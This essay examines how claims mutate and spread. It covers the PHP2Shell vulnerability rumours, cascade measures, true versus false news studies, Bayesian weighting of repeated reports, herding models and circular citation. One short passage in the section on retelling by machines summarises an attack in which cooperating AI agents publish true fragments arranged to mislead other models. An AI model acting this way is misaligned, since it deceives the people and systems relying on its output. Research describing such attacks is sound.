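| Versions | 5.4 and later; in one account 5, 6, 7 and 8 | Patched releases for 8.2 to 8.5 |
| Temporary protection | Switch off a feature that tracks the progress of uploads | This setting helps only with the second flaw |
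| First stopgap for the worse flaw | Missing from the write-ups Daubois read | Remove PHP's own memory limit, with other limits in place |
| Overall danger | Critical, update at once | Critical, update at once |

The wrong score may be the result of a lost attribution rather than sharpening. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists 9.2 as PHP's rating and 10.0 as watchTowr's. If watchTowr made its own assessment, retellers repeated its score correctly but left out who had assigned it. The difference hardly mattered to anyone deciding what to do, since both scores count as critical.

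The one invented entry in the list of versions was PHP 6, which never shipped. Someone may have filled in every number from 5 to 8. The rest of the wide range was more accurate than it looks. Tzadik and colleagues trace the problem back to version 5.4, and Daubois found the underlying mechanism in even older code, though he had seen no exploit for those versions. PHP's list was shorter because it covered the releases that the project still supports. Barnes (2026), in *PHP Security Releases Fix Two Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, adds that the team published source-code fixes for three older versions, 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1. An administrator who read the official patch list as a complete list of vulnerable versions would have made a more dangerous mistake than one who trusted the wider list.

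The most repeated advice concerned the upload setting, and this was the error Daubois most wanted to correct. People offered the setting as a fix for the first flaw, but it belonged to the second. Barnes agrees with Daubois about which flaw the setting belongs to, but Tzadik and colleagues list an upload-progress bug under the first flaw's number. The finders and the maintainers may have grouped the bugs differently, in which case some of the confusion began with them. Either way, the setting was not a fix. On the day of the release, Tsai (2026) collected early reactions in *PHP2Shell*, including a reply from the PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard that updating was the only mitigation.

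Assimilation could plausibly explain why the stopgap went missing, since people expect security advice to tighten limits and this advice removed one. But secrecy explains at least as much, because people outside the embargo could not read the advisory that contained the stopgap. Once the advisory was public, Barnes passed the advice on correctly.

Daubois concludes that the rumors had the severity right and most of the details wrong. That is a little harsh, given how close the version range was, and he grants that some of the advice on limiting request size matched the advisory. For the next leak, he recommends trusting the severity and checking the mitigation. Checking the mitigation is sound advice, but trusting the severity rests on a case in which the leakers had seen real documents, and the RSA rumor a month later spread without any.

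### The first attacks and the dispute over overreaction

Reports of attacks then changed in much the same way, largely because "exploitation" can mean either trying or succeeding. Amazon announced that one of its honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks, had received an exploitation attempt on 17 October, four days before the patch. In the statement Tsai quotes, Amazon added that it was unclear how the attacker had learned of the flaw, and later that it was unclear whether any of the early attempts it had recorded would have worked on a real system. Poireault (2026) kept "attempt" in the headline, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, while Arghire (2026) left it out of the headline, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, but used it in the line underneath.

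Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*, reports that the internet company Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by the next day. As of 22 October, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen one succeed. The vice-president of the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, admitted that his agency had expected attackers to move much faster. But one researcher told CNBC that his team had built a working exploit in less than a day. These accounts can all be true, because a team can make an exploit work on its own server long before anyone can use it widely.

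By then some people felt that the industry had raised a false alarm. Japanese banks and airlines had taken services offline, and administrators had dropped other work to install the patch. In *I want my Wednesday back*, the freelance developer Luitjes (2026) examined the best public exploit he could find on 23 October and concluded that it would be slow and unreliable against a busy website. He agreed that people should patch quickly, but objected to vendors who had predicted mass attacks within 15 minutes. He also pointed out that reports of exploitation "in the wild" referred only to attempts. Luitjes cautioned that he doesn't write exploits for a living and might turn out to be wrong.

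The part about attempts was out of date within days. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the situation on 26 October. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers he had deliberately set up to be easy to attack. The security company Trail of Bits reportedly had an unreleased exploit that worked against ordinary production servers, which would undercut Luitjes's technical argument. But Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn a statement linking PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency, and there was still no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation.

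Two days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries. Dream Research, which had found traces of what appears to be the same campaign, counted 25 servers, some of them in a US government-affiliated environment, and suspected Chinese attackers working with AI. The counts may differ because one of the machines was not a firewall, but that is a guess. Corvin's story also appeared under a second title that called the "government-linked" network a "US government network".

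PHP2Shell did lead to real break-ins, but the known ones were few, and the predicted wave did not come in October. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether it had been a real emergency or mass hysteria. The low number of victims can't settle this by itself. It might mean that the flaws were hard to exploit, as the BSI and Luitjes thought, or that the rush to patch and the blocking rules that Cloudflare and others had prepared in advance worked. Both explanations are probably partly right. Given what people knew on 21 October, updating the same day was sensible, but nobody had good evidence for a 15-minute deadline.

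Reassuring claims needed correction too. Tzadik and colleagues had written that the October patch fixed the problem at its core and eliminated all variants. On 19 November, Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reported more fixes, including one for an incomplete PHP2Shell fix. The same day, Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, described another flaw that affected the upload-progress feature. Administrators who had followed the mistaken advice in October and left that feature off may have gained some protection by luck.

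### Retelling by machines

Language models now do some of the retelling, writing summaries, headlines and whole news sites that then become input for other models. Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield, in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (2023), gave an early version of ChatGPT material from older experiments on people and had it retell its own retellings. Its retellings favoured negative and threatening content, as people's do. Jérémy Perez and colleagues, in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), passed texts along chains of models and found that biases too small to matter in a single output could build up over many. The drift was stronger when the instructions were open-ended than when they tightly constrained the task. Newer models may summarise more faithfully, but any bias that is consistent from one step to the next will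 still tend to accumulate.

A model can also reach a false conclusion when everything it reads is true. *Lying with Truths* (2026) describes an attack in which cooperating AI agents publish only true fragments, chosen and arranged to suggest a false conclusion. Other models often drew that conclusion and passed it on. The PHP2Shell advice was unintentionally similar. Both flaws, the setting and the danger were real, but the setting did not protect against the worse flaw. Checking each fragment separately would not have exposed the mistake.

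Automated retelling also produces underclaims. In August 2026 an automated website described OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as fictional. The model was real, and OpenAI later credited it with helping to find the PHP flaws, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. Calif and OpenAI submitted their first reports on 11 August, so Sol was probably already being used on PHP that month. The website probably made the error because a language model is trained on text collected up to a certain date, so a newer model's name can look invented unless the language model searches for it. Automated sites are therefore most likely to make this mistake about the newest models, for which readers have the fewest other sources.

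## How far and how fast claims spread

A distorted claim does little harm if hardly anyone sees it. The most quoted research on spread compared true and false stories on Twitter, now X, and found that false ones spread farther and faster. Later work has changed what that result seems to mean, and studies of Facebook point partly the other way.

### Measuring a reshare cascade

Each link in the tree of a reshare cascade joins a person who reshared the post to the person they got it from, and the original post is the root. Researchers usually measure five things:

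- Size is the number of people in the tree.
- Depth is the number of links in the longest chain of reshares from the root.
- Breadth is the largest number of people at any one distance from the root.
- Speed is how quickly the cascade reaches a given size or depth.
- Structural virality is the average distance between all pairs of people in the tree.

For a tree *T* of *n* people, where *d* is the number of links between the two people in a pair, structural virality is

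*v*(*T*) = (sum of *d* over all pairs) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

Two reshare trees of ten people can differ in the average distance between pairs of people. In a star, nine people reshare directly from the original poster. Each is one link from the poster, which gives 9 pairs at distance 1, and two links from every other resharer, which gives 36 pairs at distance 2. The average distance is (9 + 72)/45 = 1.8. In a chain, each person reshares from the one before. The distances add up to 165, and the average is 165/45, or about 3.7. The star has a depth of 1 and a breadth of 9, and the chain has a depth of 9 and a breadth of 1.

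The structural virality of a star stays below 2 however many accounts it includes, whereas that of a chain of *n* accounts is (*n* + 1)/3, which grows without limit. So in a large cascade, a value near 2 means that most people got the post from one account, and a much higher value means that it passed from person to person.

Simpler measures can miss this difference. As *Finding polarised communities and tracking information diffusion on Twitter* (2023) explains, a big broadcast with one long side branch can have the same maximum depth as a viral post. Average depth can also mislead. Suppose a post passes along a chain of ten people, and the tenth is a celebrity whose 990 followers reshare it. The average resharer is about ten links from the root, which looks viral, but the structural virality is only 2.1.

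Researchers often have to infer part of a cascade's tree, the record of who got the post from whom. X, Bluesky and Threads credit every reshare to the original poster, so the raw data make every cascade look like a star, with all reshares linked directly to the original post. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) warns that the potential for error grows with the size of the cascade. Published figures for depth and structural virality on these platforms are therefore less certain than figures for size.

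### True and false stories on Twitter

In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) studied about 126,000 Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017, in which about 3 million people tweeted or retweeted more than 4.5 million times. They looked for replies that linked to one of six fact-checking sites, such as Snopes and PolitiFact, then collected the post each reply answered and its retweets. They used the fact-checkers' verdicts to label the cascades "true", "false" or "mixed". The six organisations agreed 95 to 98% of the time.

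False stories spread more than true ones on every measure. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people and about 20 times as long to reach a depth of ten. No true story went deeper than ten, while some false ones reached 19. The gap was widest in politics but existed in every category, including science.

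These figures describe single cascades, but one story can start many. If ten people each post the same claim in their own words, Vosoughi and colleagues count ten cascades. True stories were more likely than false ones to have over 1,000 cascades, perhaps because many people pick up real news independently. Comparing single cascades may therefore exaggerate how much farther false stories spread in total. It is also a poor way to measure how AI rumors spread, because accounts that pass on leaks about new models often write their own posts, and each post starts a new cascade.

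Vosoughi and colleagues found that people who spread false stories had fewer followers, tweeted less and had joined Twitter more recently than people who spread true ones. After adjusting for the original poster's account, false stories were still 70% more likely to be retweeted.

Vosoughi and colleagues suggested that false rumors spread further and faster because they are more novel. For about 5,000 users, they compared the rumors each had retweeted with a sample of the tweets that user had seen over the previous 60 days, using a statistical model that sorts text into 200 topics. False rumors differed more from what people had been seeing. Replies to them also contained more words expressing surprise and disgust, while replies to true rumors contained more words expressing sadness, joy, anticipation and trust. The researchers note that this doesn't prove novelty causes retweets. Novelty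 may also give false claims less of an advantage when the subject is a new AI model, because accurate reports about it are new too.

Finally, they used detection software to compare the results with and without bots. Bots sped up true and false stories about equally, so the difference in how the stories spread came from human choices. This finding is probably the most outdated, since the data end in 2017, before language models could write convincing posts cheaply.

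### Cascades of the same size

Larger cascades tend to be deeper and broader because they are larger. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) therefore reanalysed the Twitter data using samples of true and false cascades with identical sizes. The differences in depth, breadth and structural virality almost vanished. False stories reached 100 people more often than true ones, but among the cascades that reached 100 people, the two kinds looked alike. The method can detect real differences in shape, because cascades of videos, images, news and petitions still differed after the same matching.

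Juul, Strogatz and Ugander, in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, explain why this might happen, using a simple model of an epidemic in a very large population. At each moment the next event is either that someone passes the story on, with probability *p*, or that someone loses interest, with probability 1 − *p*. A cascade of four people always takes three passings-on and four losses of interest, whatever its shape. Any particular sequence of events that produces it has probability

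*p*³(1 − *p*)⁴ × (a factor for who passed it to whom)

and the last factor doesn't depend on *p*. A more infectious story produces large cascades more often, but the mix of stars and chains at any given size stays the same. The Twitter data fit the idea that people pass on true and false stories in much the same way and are just readier to pass on the false ones. They don't prove it, because different mechanisms could produce similar trees.

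A small difference in readiness is enough to produce a large difference in depth. Suppose that each share of a true story leads to 0.5 further shares on average, and each share of a false one to 0.85, which is 70% more. The average cascade then has 2 people for the true story and 6.7 for the false one. Ten steps from the root, the expected number of shares is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, for the true story and 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.2, for the false one, a 200-fold difference. (The 0.5 and 0.85 are invented.)

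Johan Ugander argues in Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* that demoting accounts with huge followings, or flagging posts that have passed through long chains of shares, would slow true and false news equally. He prefers measures that make each person less likely to pass on something false, such as asking people to think about accuracy before they share. The corrections X attaches to posts through Community Notes may work partly this way, since *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* reports large drops in engagement after a note appears.

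The shape of a cascade gives little help in judging a claim once the cascade's size is known. *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) found that fake news on the Chinese platform Weibo was more structurally viral than true news overall, but its examples include a true story involving 630 people and a fake one involving 600 that both spread as almost pure broadcasts.

*Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) examined individual retweets, controlled for cascade size, and still found differences between true and false rumors that the simple epidemic model leaves out. The advantage of false rumors grew with distance from the root of the cascade. This may be compatible with Juul and Ugander's result if the effect is real but too small to change the shape of a cascade much.

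The model also treats every exposure alike. Casanova and Alvarez (2026) studied election rumors in nearly 15 million posts on Truth Social, a platform with mostly conservative users. In *Beyond the "Truth"*, they report that people became more likely to share a rumor with each additional exposure. Repetition may have made the rumor more believable, or users may have been copying one another. But people who often see a rumor also tend to have friends who believe it, and might have shared it without the repeated exposure.

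### Facebook, Reddit and stories that return

In *Rumor Cascades*, Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues (2014) traced 16,672 cascades of Facebook photos that carried rumors, with more than 62 million shares in total. True rumors were shared more than false ones, averaging 163 shares per upload compared with 108. Rumors in general also spread through longer chains of reshares than other photos with similar numbers of shares.

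Vosoughi and colleagues do not consider this result definitive, because the study used a smaller sample from 2013, before what they call the rise of false news, and measured shares rather than speed or breadth. Who posted the claims first may also have affected the result. Facebook pages, which can have millions of followers, started 63% of the true cascades but only about half of the false ones.

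In a much larger study, *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, on about a billion posts that US adults had reshared at least once. They could see which post each person had clicked to reshare, so they had to infer much less about how posts spread than researchers studying Twitter did. Posts that fact-checkers had rated false spread more slowly than other posts and in longer, narrower chains, even when the number of reshares was the same.

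| | Twitter, 2006–2017 | Facebook photos, 2013 | Facebook, 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | False and true stories | False and true rumors | Posts rated false and all posts, with at least 100 reshares |
| Average or typical size | False larger | True larger (163 and 108 shares) | False smaller (682 and 919 reshares) |
| Depth | False deeper, but almost no difference at equal size | Little difference | False deeper, even at equal size |
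| Speed | False faster | Not compared | False slower |

González-Bailón and colleagues think moderation is the most likely reason. Facebook reduced the visibility of pages and groups that repeatedly posted misinformation, but did not penalise ordinary users as much. False posts then had to travel from person to person. In May 2021 Facebook extended the policy to users, and the researchers propose checking whether the long chains disappeared afterwards. Without that test, their explanation is plausible but unproven. The comparison group also differs from the one on Twitter, because only about 2,000 of the 12 million large cascades were rated "true" and nearly all the rest were unchecked.

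The data also included view counts, which most studies of spread lack. Among posts with at least 100 reshares, 24% of those from pages reached 100,000 views, compared with 8% of those from ordinary users. Most people read without resharing, so a developer's announcement could reach a very large audience even if its reshare cascade was unremarkable.

*Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter* (Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger, 2025) cites *Conspiracy vs science* (2020) as finding patterns on Reddit similar to those on Twitter. But the Reddit study compared conspiracy stories with science stories. Vosoughi and colleagues had objected to earlier work of this kind because a conspiracy story can be true and a science story false. Treating a comparison of "leaks" about AI models with "research" as a comparison of falsehood with truth would have the same problem.

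Kauk and colleagues mainly studied stories that come back. In the standard epidemic model, people are susceptible, then infected, then recovered, so a story rises once and dies out. Real stories often have many irregular peaks because outside events revive them. They counted the peaks for 123 fact-checked stories in about 2 million tweets and found between 1 and 31 per story. Ambiguous stories, which fact-checkers had rated somewhere between true and false, returned more often. Falsehood by itself was not a significant predictor, although the best model included both falsehood and ambiguity. The evidence is thin, since only nine stories were rated mixed and the models explained little of the variation.

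The finding would still fit capability claims well. A claim that has lost its baseline or test conditions is usually partly true, and each new model gives people a reason to repeat it. Friggeri and colleagues describe a chain message about a month with five Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays, which supposedly happens once every 823 years. When the message returned, people had updated the month but kept the false 823-year figure. Someone could just as easily put a new model's name into an old claim.

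Partly true claims may also do more damage than false ones. Kauk and colleagues cite a finding by Allen and colleagues that accurate but misleading content about COVID-19 vaccines did 46 times as much to discourage vaccination as outright misinformation.

### The limits of fact-checked data

Nearly all of this research depends on stories that fact-checkers chose to examine. They choose stories that look doubtful and matter to many people, so 45% of the rumors that Friggeri and colleagues took from Snopes were false and only 26% were true. *Analysis of Emotion in Rumour Threads on Social Media* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes three other collections that researchers often use to study rumors. The stories in two of them came from rumor-tracking sites such as Snopes, and journalists labeled the third, which covers nine news events.

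The way researchers find the posts adds a second bias. Friggeri and colleagues could detect a cascade only if somebody had commented with a link to Snopes. If each share has a probability *p* of attracting such a comment, the chance of detecting a cascade with *n* shares is about 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.3%, roughly their estimate, a cascade of ten shares has a 3% chance of entering the data and one of 1,000 shares has a 95% chance. False rumors also attracted these links slightly more often than true ones. Vosoughi and colleagues found their cascades through replies with links, so their main sample probably favors large cascades too.

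"The spread of true and false news online" also tested whether fact-checkers' choice of stories explained its main finding, that false stories spread farther and faster than true ones. Three students researched a second sample of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered, and agreed on the verdict for 90% of them. False stories again spread farther and faster, so the finding is unlikely to be just a product of what fact-checkers select, at least for Twitter at that time.

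Capability claims are hard to check, and most never reach a fact-checker. A web search can rarely settle whether a model can write a working exploit, for example. Finding out takes access to the right version, a suitable test and often many attempts, and the answer can change within months as new models appear. Claims that AI can't do something may be especially rare in fact-checked data, because they seldom look like rumors. Research based on fact-checked claims therefore gives little basis for predicting whether claims that overstate AI capabilities spread farther or faster than claims that understate them.

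### What is known about claims about AI

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, compared how news articles, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit present language models in health. They collected 62,783 English-language items from December 2022 to December 2024 and kept 21,773 after filtering out irrelevant ones with the help of a language model.

The tone was generally positive in all five channels and grew more positive over the two years. Most items described single cases rather than wider effects. When items mentioned risks, they mostly meant wrong or poor information, and few explained that a language model generates text rather than looking it up. News and press releases concentrated on clinical uses and more often discussed consequences for society. TikTok and Reddit posts focused more on wellbeing and mental health, varied more in tone and in how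 human they made the models seem, and mentioned risks less often.

What people hear about AI depends partly on where they hear it. Someone who relies on TikTok will probably hear more about AI as a source of emotional support and less about its risks. Zhou and colleagues measured tone and content rather than truth, so their study can't show which channel is more accurate. Growing enthusiasm could be hype or a fair response to improving models. They also compared separate items, without following one claim from a press release to Reddit or counting how many people shared it.

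None of the studies described here tracks reshares of claims about what AI models can do. A dataset that did would have to start from the claims instead of from fact-checks. Researchers could collect every public post from the weeks around several releases that attributes an ability or a failure to a named model, including posts that nobody reshared. They would need a great many posts, since only 1.2% of the reshared Facebook posts in the 2020 study reached 100 reshares. For each claim, they would record the model version, task, help given to the model, baseline, success rate, number of attempts and source, and note which of these were missing.

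Researchers would have to judge each claim twice, once against the evidence available on the day it was posted and again some months later. A rumor that nobody could confirm in November may turn out to be right in December, and a single "true or false" label would hide that. Overclaims, underclaims, outdated claims and unsettled claims would each need their own label. Experts could directly test a random sample of the claims, so that the results wouldn't depend on which claims attracted attention.

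Reshare trees miss screenshots, paraphrases and new posts, so to follow a claim properly, researchers would also have to connect these across platforms. They would also want view counts and the size of each poster's audience, and would compare overclaims with underclaims both in total reach and at equal cascade size.

Much of the sorting could be automated. Casanova and Alvarez used a trained classifier, keyword filters and two passes by a language model to find just under 100,000 rumor posts on Truth Social. They matched posts against a US government agency's published list of common election rumors and the facts about each. For AI, researchers would have to build such a list and keep it current. They would also have to give the labeling model up-to-date information about new releases, or it might mark accurate posts as false, as the automated website did when it called GPT-5.6 Sol fictional.

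## Why many repetitions can add little evidence

Someone who follows AI news may see the same claim about a new model dozens of times in a day, and each repetition makes it feel more certain. If the people repeating the claim all read the same post, their repetitions are hardly better evidence than the post itself. They would be strong evidence if dozens of people had each tested the model.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

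Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99, and the rule then says:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a security researcher has a 50% chance of posting "Model M wrote a working exploit" if M can do that, and a 10% chance if it can't, perhaps because she misread a crash. The likelihood ratio of her post is then 5.

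A reader who gave the claim a 1% chance beforehand should now put the odds at 5 to 99, or about 4.8%, so the claim is still unlikely after one fairly good report. Five such reports from people who tested M separately multiply the odds by 5⁵, or 3,125, and raise the probability to about 97%. But if four of the five people copied the first, the probability stays at about 4.8%, because those four would have posted the same thing whether or not the claim was true.

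The same arithmetic applies to reports of failure. A reader who starts at 50% and sees one failed attempt with a likelihood ratio of 1/5 should lower their estimate to about 17%. Five independent failures would lower it to 0.03%, but five retellings of one failure would leave it at 17%.

Multiplying is valid only if the reports are independent, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* notes in its worked example. More exactly, given that M can do the task, or given that it can't, one report should not change the probability of the others.

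A reshare can provide some evidence for a claim if the person sharing it is selective. If an expert is twice as likely to reshare a true claim about an exploit as a false one, her reshare has a likelihood ratio of 2, even though she didn't test the claim. Most people probably don't filter that well. If they are more likely to reshare false claims about AI than true ones, as Vosoughi and colleagues found for stories on Twitter, an ordinary reshare would count slightly against a claim.

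Many reports are neither independent nor exact copies. Two users may run M separately but with the same prompt from the same blog, and two journalists may ring the same employee. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent reports such a group is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of reports and *r* is the correlation between them, which is 0 for independent reports and 1 for copies. A hundred reports with *r* = 0.5 count as about two independent ones. If each report has a likelihood ratio of 5, together they raise the reader's probability that the claim is true from 1% to about 20%, whereas a hundred independent reports would make it practically certain. The effective number of reports can never exceed 1/*r*, so when *r* = 0.5 the limit is two, even with a million reports.

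The formula was designed for averages of measurements, so it is only a rough guide for posts, and in practice nobody knows *r* for a rumor. It is still useful for deciding what to look for, because after a hundred reports that share a source, one report from a different source adds more evidence than another thousand of the same kind.

### How a herd forms

Copied wording is fairly easy to spot. It is harder to notice herding, where people write their own posts but take their verdict from others. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that sensible people can herd. In their model, people choose one after another whether to adopt something. Each has some private evidence and can see earlier choices, but not the evidence behind them.

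Suppose commentators are deciding whether to call model M a breakthrough or a flop. Each has tried M briefly, and a brief trial points to the right answer 70% of the time. Before anyone posts, the two answers are equally likely.

1. The first commentator has only her own trial, so she posts what it showed.
2. The second can infer the first trial from the first post. If his own trial agrees, he posts the same verdict. If it disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced and he tosses a coin.
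3. If the first two posts disagree, they cancel out and the third commentator is in the same position as the first. If both say "breakthrough", she should agree even if her own trial went badly. The two posts have a likelihood ratio of about 3 in favour of a breakthrough, and her bad trial has a ratio of only about 2.3 against it.
4. The fourth knows that the third would have posted "breakthrough" whatever her trial showed, so her post tells him nothing. He faces the same two informative posts as she did and also follows them. So does everyone after him.

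If M really is a breakthrough, the first two commentators start a correct herd with a probability of 59.5% and a wrong one with a probability of 19.5%. The remaining 21% of the time they disagree and the process starts again. The chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore 0.195/0.79, or about 25%. For trials of accuracy *p*, the general formula is

chance of a wrong herd = (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²))

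A herd usually starts quickly. The chance that none has started after ten people is about 0.04%. But a herd is only slightly more likely to be right than one person. The last column of the table shows what would happen if eleven commentators published their trials and went with the majority.

| Accuracy of each trial | One person is wrong | The herd is wrong | Eleven people who share their trials are wrong |
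|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 25% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | 0.03% |

People have the information needed for a better answer, but they don't share it. In this model, a thousand commentators who all say "breakthrough" provide a likelihood ratio of about 3, whereas ten favourable trials published separately would provide one of nearly 5,000.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) independently reached a similar result. In its model, people who watch earlier choices end up following others instead of using what they know, which makes the group do worse. Both models limit what people can reveal. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite Lee's result that groups generally reach the right answer if people can choose from a continuous range of actions instead of a few. For example, a commentator who writes "60% likely to be a breakthrough" reveals more about her trial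 than one who writes "breakthrough".

Well-informed people can make matters worse by going first. If the first commentator's trial of a model is slightly more accurate than everyone else's, the second should ignore his own and follow her, and so should everyone after him, so the group's opinion rests on a single trial. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that later people would be better off if she were slightly less accurate than they are, because the second would then use his own evidence. On X, a leak account with a good reputation may have this effect. Its followers are right to trust it more than themselves, but their agreement adds no evidence for its claims.

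### Why herds are fragile

Because a herd depends on so little evidence, a small amount of new evidence can break it. Suppose that after a thousand posts calling M a breakthrough, somebody publishes one unfavourable trial that everyone can see. That trial nearly cancels the evidence from the two posts that started the herd. The next commentator goes back to trusting her own trial, and the verdict may soon flip. Conformity caused by social pressure, by contrast, gets stronger as more people join.

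Because herds are fragile, they can become more accurate if good public information keeps arriving. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that, when trials are 75% accurate and none are published, 81% of groups are in the correct herd by the thousandth person. Publishing an average of one trial per thousand people raises this to 86%, and publishing ten raises it to 98%. But a misleading trial can break a correct herd. Vague information released at the start can also leave some people worse off, because they learn less from the choices of people who relied on it. A teaser from a developer's employee might have this effect.

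An early verdict based on two or three people's guesses should be easiest to overturn once the model is available and people can publish tests. Before release there may be no tests to publish, so the verdict can last for months.

### Herding in experiments

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model with real people in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They randomly picked one of two urns. Two-thirds of the balls were of one kind in the first urn and of the other kind in the second. Each participant privately saw one ball, then announced which urn they thought it came from, and earned money if they were right. In most rounds where the earlier guesses outweighed a participant's own ball, participants followed the guesses, and some of the resulting herds were wrong. Hung and Plott repeated the experiment in *Information Cascades* (2001) and also tried rules that rewarded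 people for matching one another. They again saw substantial herding. Commentators who gain followers by agreeing with their audience have a somewhat similar incentive to match others.

However, people don't trust others as much as the model assumes. In *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon et al., 2026), participants also drew balls from an urn. They gave a partner's draws 41% less weight than their own, even when they sat next to the partner and watched. With this discount, commentators in the model would no longer toss coins, because one facing balanced evidence would go with her own trial. The chance of a wrong herd would fall from about 25% to 16%. Herds would still form, because two earlier verdicts, each given 59% of the weight of a commentator's own trial, would together outweigh it.

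People judging a consensus may also look for insincerity when the problem is herding. In three experiments, Richardson et al. (2025) found that people realise that status and the majority view can make someone's public opinion differ from their private one. Their trust in a consensus depended on how well they thought it matched what its members really believed. That would protect them from a crowd that is pretending, but people who follow a herd can sincerely believe what they repeat.

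The best-known test on a real website is *Social Influence Bias* (*Science*, 2013), in which Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor worked with a news site similar to Reddit to randomly alter the ratings of some comments. Because the boosts were random, comment quality could not explain the difference in later ratings. Taylor's *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013) describes the main finding as evidence that seeing earlier ratings causes people to rate differently, so a comment's final score depends partly on the ratings it gets early on.

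According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. The next person to view a comment with an artificially positive rating was 32% more likely to upvote it, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. A negative rating also attracted more negative votes, but positive votes from other users more than offset them. Duncan Watts, who studies social influence, suggested the asymmetry would make sense if the site's users generally tended to vote positively.

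This is good evidence that early votes affect which posts people see, but weaker evidence about what they believe, because people may upvote a post for being funny or clearly explained. An early upvote should also help an underclaim such as "M is useless" as much as an overclaim such as "M is a breakthrough". The researchers found positive herding for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for IT or general news, the two categories where posts about a new AI model would most likely have appeared. Readers of IT stories may have known enough to judge for themselves.

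A later experiment with video on demand supports a similar conclusion. *Culling the herd* (2016) tentatively concludes that herding affects ratings less when customers can learn about a product's quality elsewhere. If so, votes on posts about a released model are somewhat more trustworthy than votes on posts about a rumored one.

### Circular citation

Formal citations can also hide how little evidence repetition adds. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced every citation behind a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many researchers believed that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim and 675 citations between them.

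He then counted citation paths, which are chains of papers that each cite the next. He found 220,553 paths supporting the claim and 28 critical of it. Paths multiply much faster than evidence does. If a paper cites three reviews and each review cites the same four experiments, twelve paths lead from that paper to only four experiments.

Four highly cited papers had data supporting the claim. All four came from the same laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same results. Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of those six came from independent laboratories, which together had examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them. Of the 214 citations to these ten papers, 94% went to the four supportive ones, although nobody had refuted the other six.

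The claim spread largely through review papers. One review, which contained no new data, lay on 63% of all citation paths, and four reviews from the same research group lay on 95%. Greenberg calls this amplification, the growth of a belief through papers that add no evidence. Commentators and newsletters may play a similar role in AI news.

Some citations also changed what the original said. One paper proposed that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Nine of the 37 citations for this point led to papers that did not discuss timing. Another study found no protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, but three papers cited it as confirmation of the claim. Within ten years, those three citations were part of 7,848 supportive paths.

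Greenberg studied why people believed the claim and ran no experiments to test it, so his counts can't show whether it was true. He also had to judge what each citation meant, although a colleague checked 17% of the papers. To test how much the missing citations mattered, he ran a simulation in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical findings available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities in the network.

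Greenberg suggests that the belief may have been an information cascade. In theory, one good contrary result should end a cascade, but here contrary results had been in print for about a decade without doing so. The likely reason is that the theory assumes everyone sees new public information, and no review mentioned these papers. Researchers also had little reason to look for them, because a grant application is stronger if it builds on an accepted idea. A careful test showing that an AI model can't do something could easily be neglected in the same way, since, as Greenberg says of negative results, there is little more to write about them.

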